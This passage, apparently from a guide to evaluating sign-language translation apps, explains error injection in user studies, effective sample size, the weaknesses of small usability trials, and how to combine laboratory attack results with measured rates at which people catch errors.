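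The hearing partner should also rate how clearly the signer communicated. If these ratings fall when the evaluator inserts errors, partners are blaming the signer for the app's mistakes. The errors would then harm the signer even if the pair corrected all of them.

The number of people matters more than the number of errors, because one person's reactions tend to resemble each other. If each pair meets m errors, and r is the correlation between a pair's reactions, then N errors are worth only about

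N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 40 pairs, six errors each and r = 0.2, the 240 errors are worth 120. A group of eight older signers would contribute 48 errors worth 24, so a detection rate of 50% would have a margin of about 20 percentage points either way. Thirty pairs in each group would reduce this to about 10 points, still too wide to detect small differences.

### What small usability trials miss

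Many apps start with a simpler trial. Suppose ten signers each sign ten scripted sentences, finish in good time and rate the app 4.5 out of 5. The developer learns whether people can find the right button, hold the phone comfortably and tolerate the delay. This is useful, and ten people are often enough to reveal a badly placed button.

The rating is much weaker evidence about errors. Someone who fails to notice that "can't" became "can" has no reason to mark the app down, so the most dangerous mistakes may not affect its score. A script also removes the partner's reply, which often reveals a misunderstanding. Ten people are too few to rule out a common problem, since one that affected 26% of all users would still have about a 5% chance of affecting none of the ten.

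A developer can improve a small trial without recruiting more people. The developer could substitute false translations for three of the scripted sentences and ask each signer, after every sentence, whether the English was right. Ten signers would give 30 chances to miss an error, which is too few to estimate the miss rate reliably but enough to show if nearly everyone overlooks a changed surname.

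### Can a user study find an attack?

A security researcher could object that people in a user study will almost never meet a real attack. If an attack affected one turn in 10,000, a study with 40 pairs and 50 turns per pair would have only about an 18% chance of including one. Real attackers also don't strike at random, so a good result would not rule out an attack, and neither do the tests on new signers and lighting.

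User studies are poorly suited to searching for attacks, because a search with access to the model can try thousands of alterations to one clip, which no group of volunteers could do. But such a search doesn't show whether the signer would have caught the false sentence before sending it, whether the partner would have questioned it, or whether they could have quickly sorted it out.

Error injection connects the two, because the evaluator can use the false sentences that a laboratory attack produced. Suppose an attack changes the surname in 20 of 150 clips that the system had translated correctly. In the invented results, 60% of wrong surnames survived the conversation, so the attack would leave a lasting error in about 12 clips, or 8%. The average survival rate across all three kinds of error is 40%, which would give eight clips, or about 5%. An attacker who knew the results would choose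 surnames, so the evaluator should use the rate for the kind of error people are worst at catching.

The calculation assumes that people react to an attack as they did in the study. Someone in a noisy clinic, or talking to a police officer, may check less carefully than a volunteer who expects mistakes. The evaluator should therefore repeat the test with distractions and time pressure. Deaf participants should help set the pass mark before anyone sees the results, so that a developer can't decide afterwards that 8% is acceptable.
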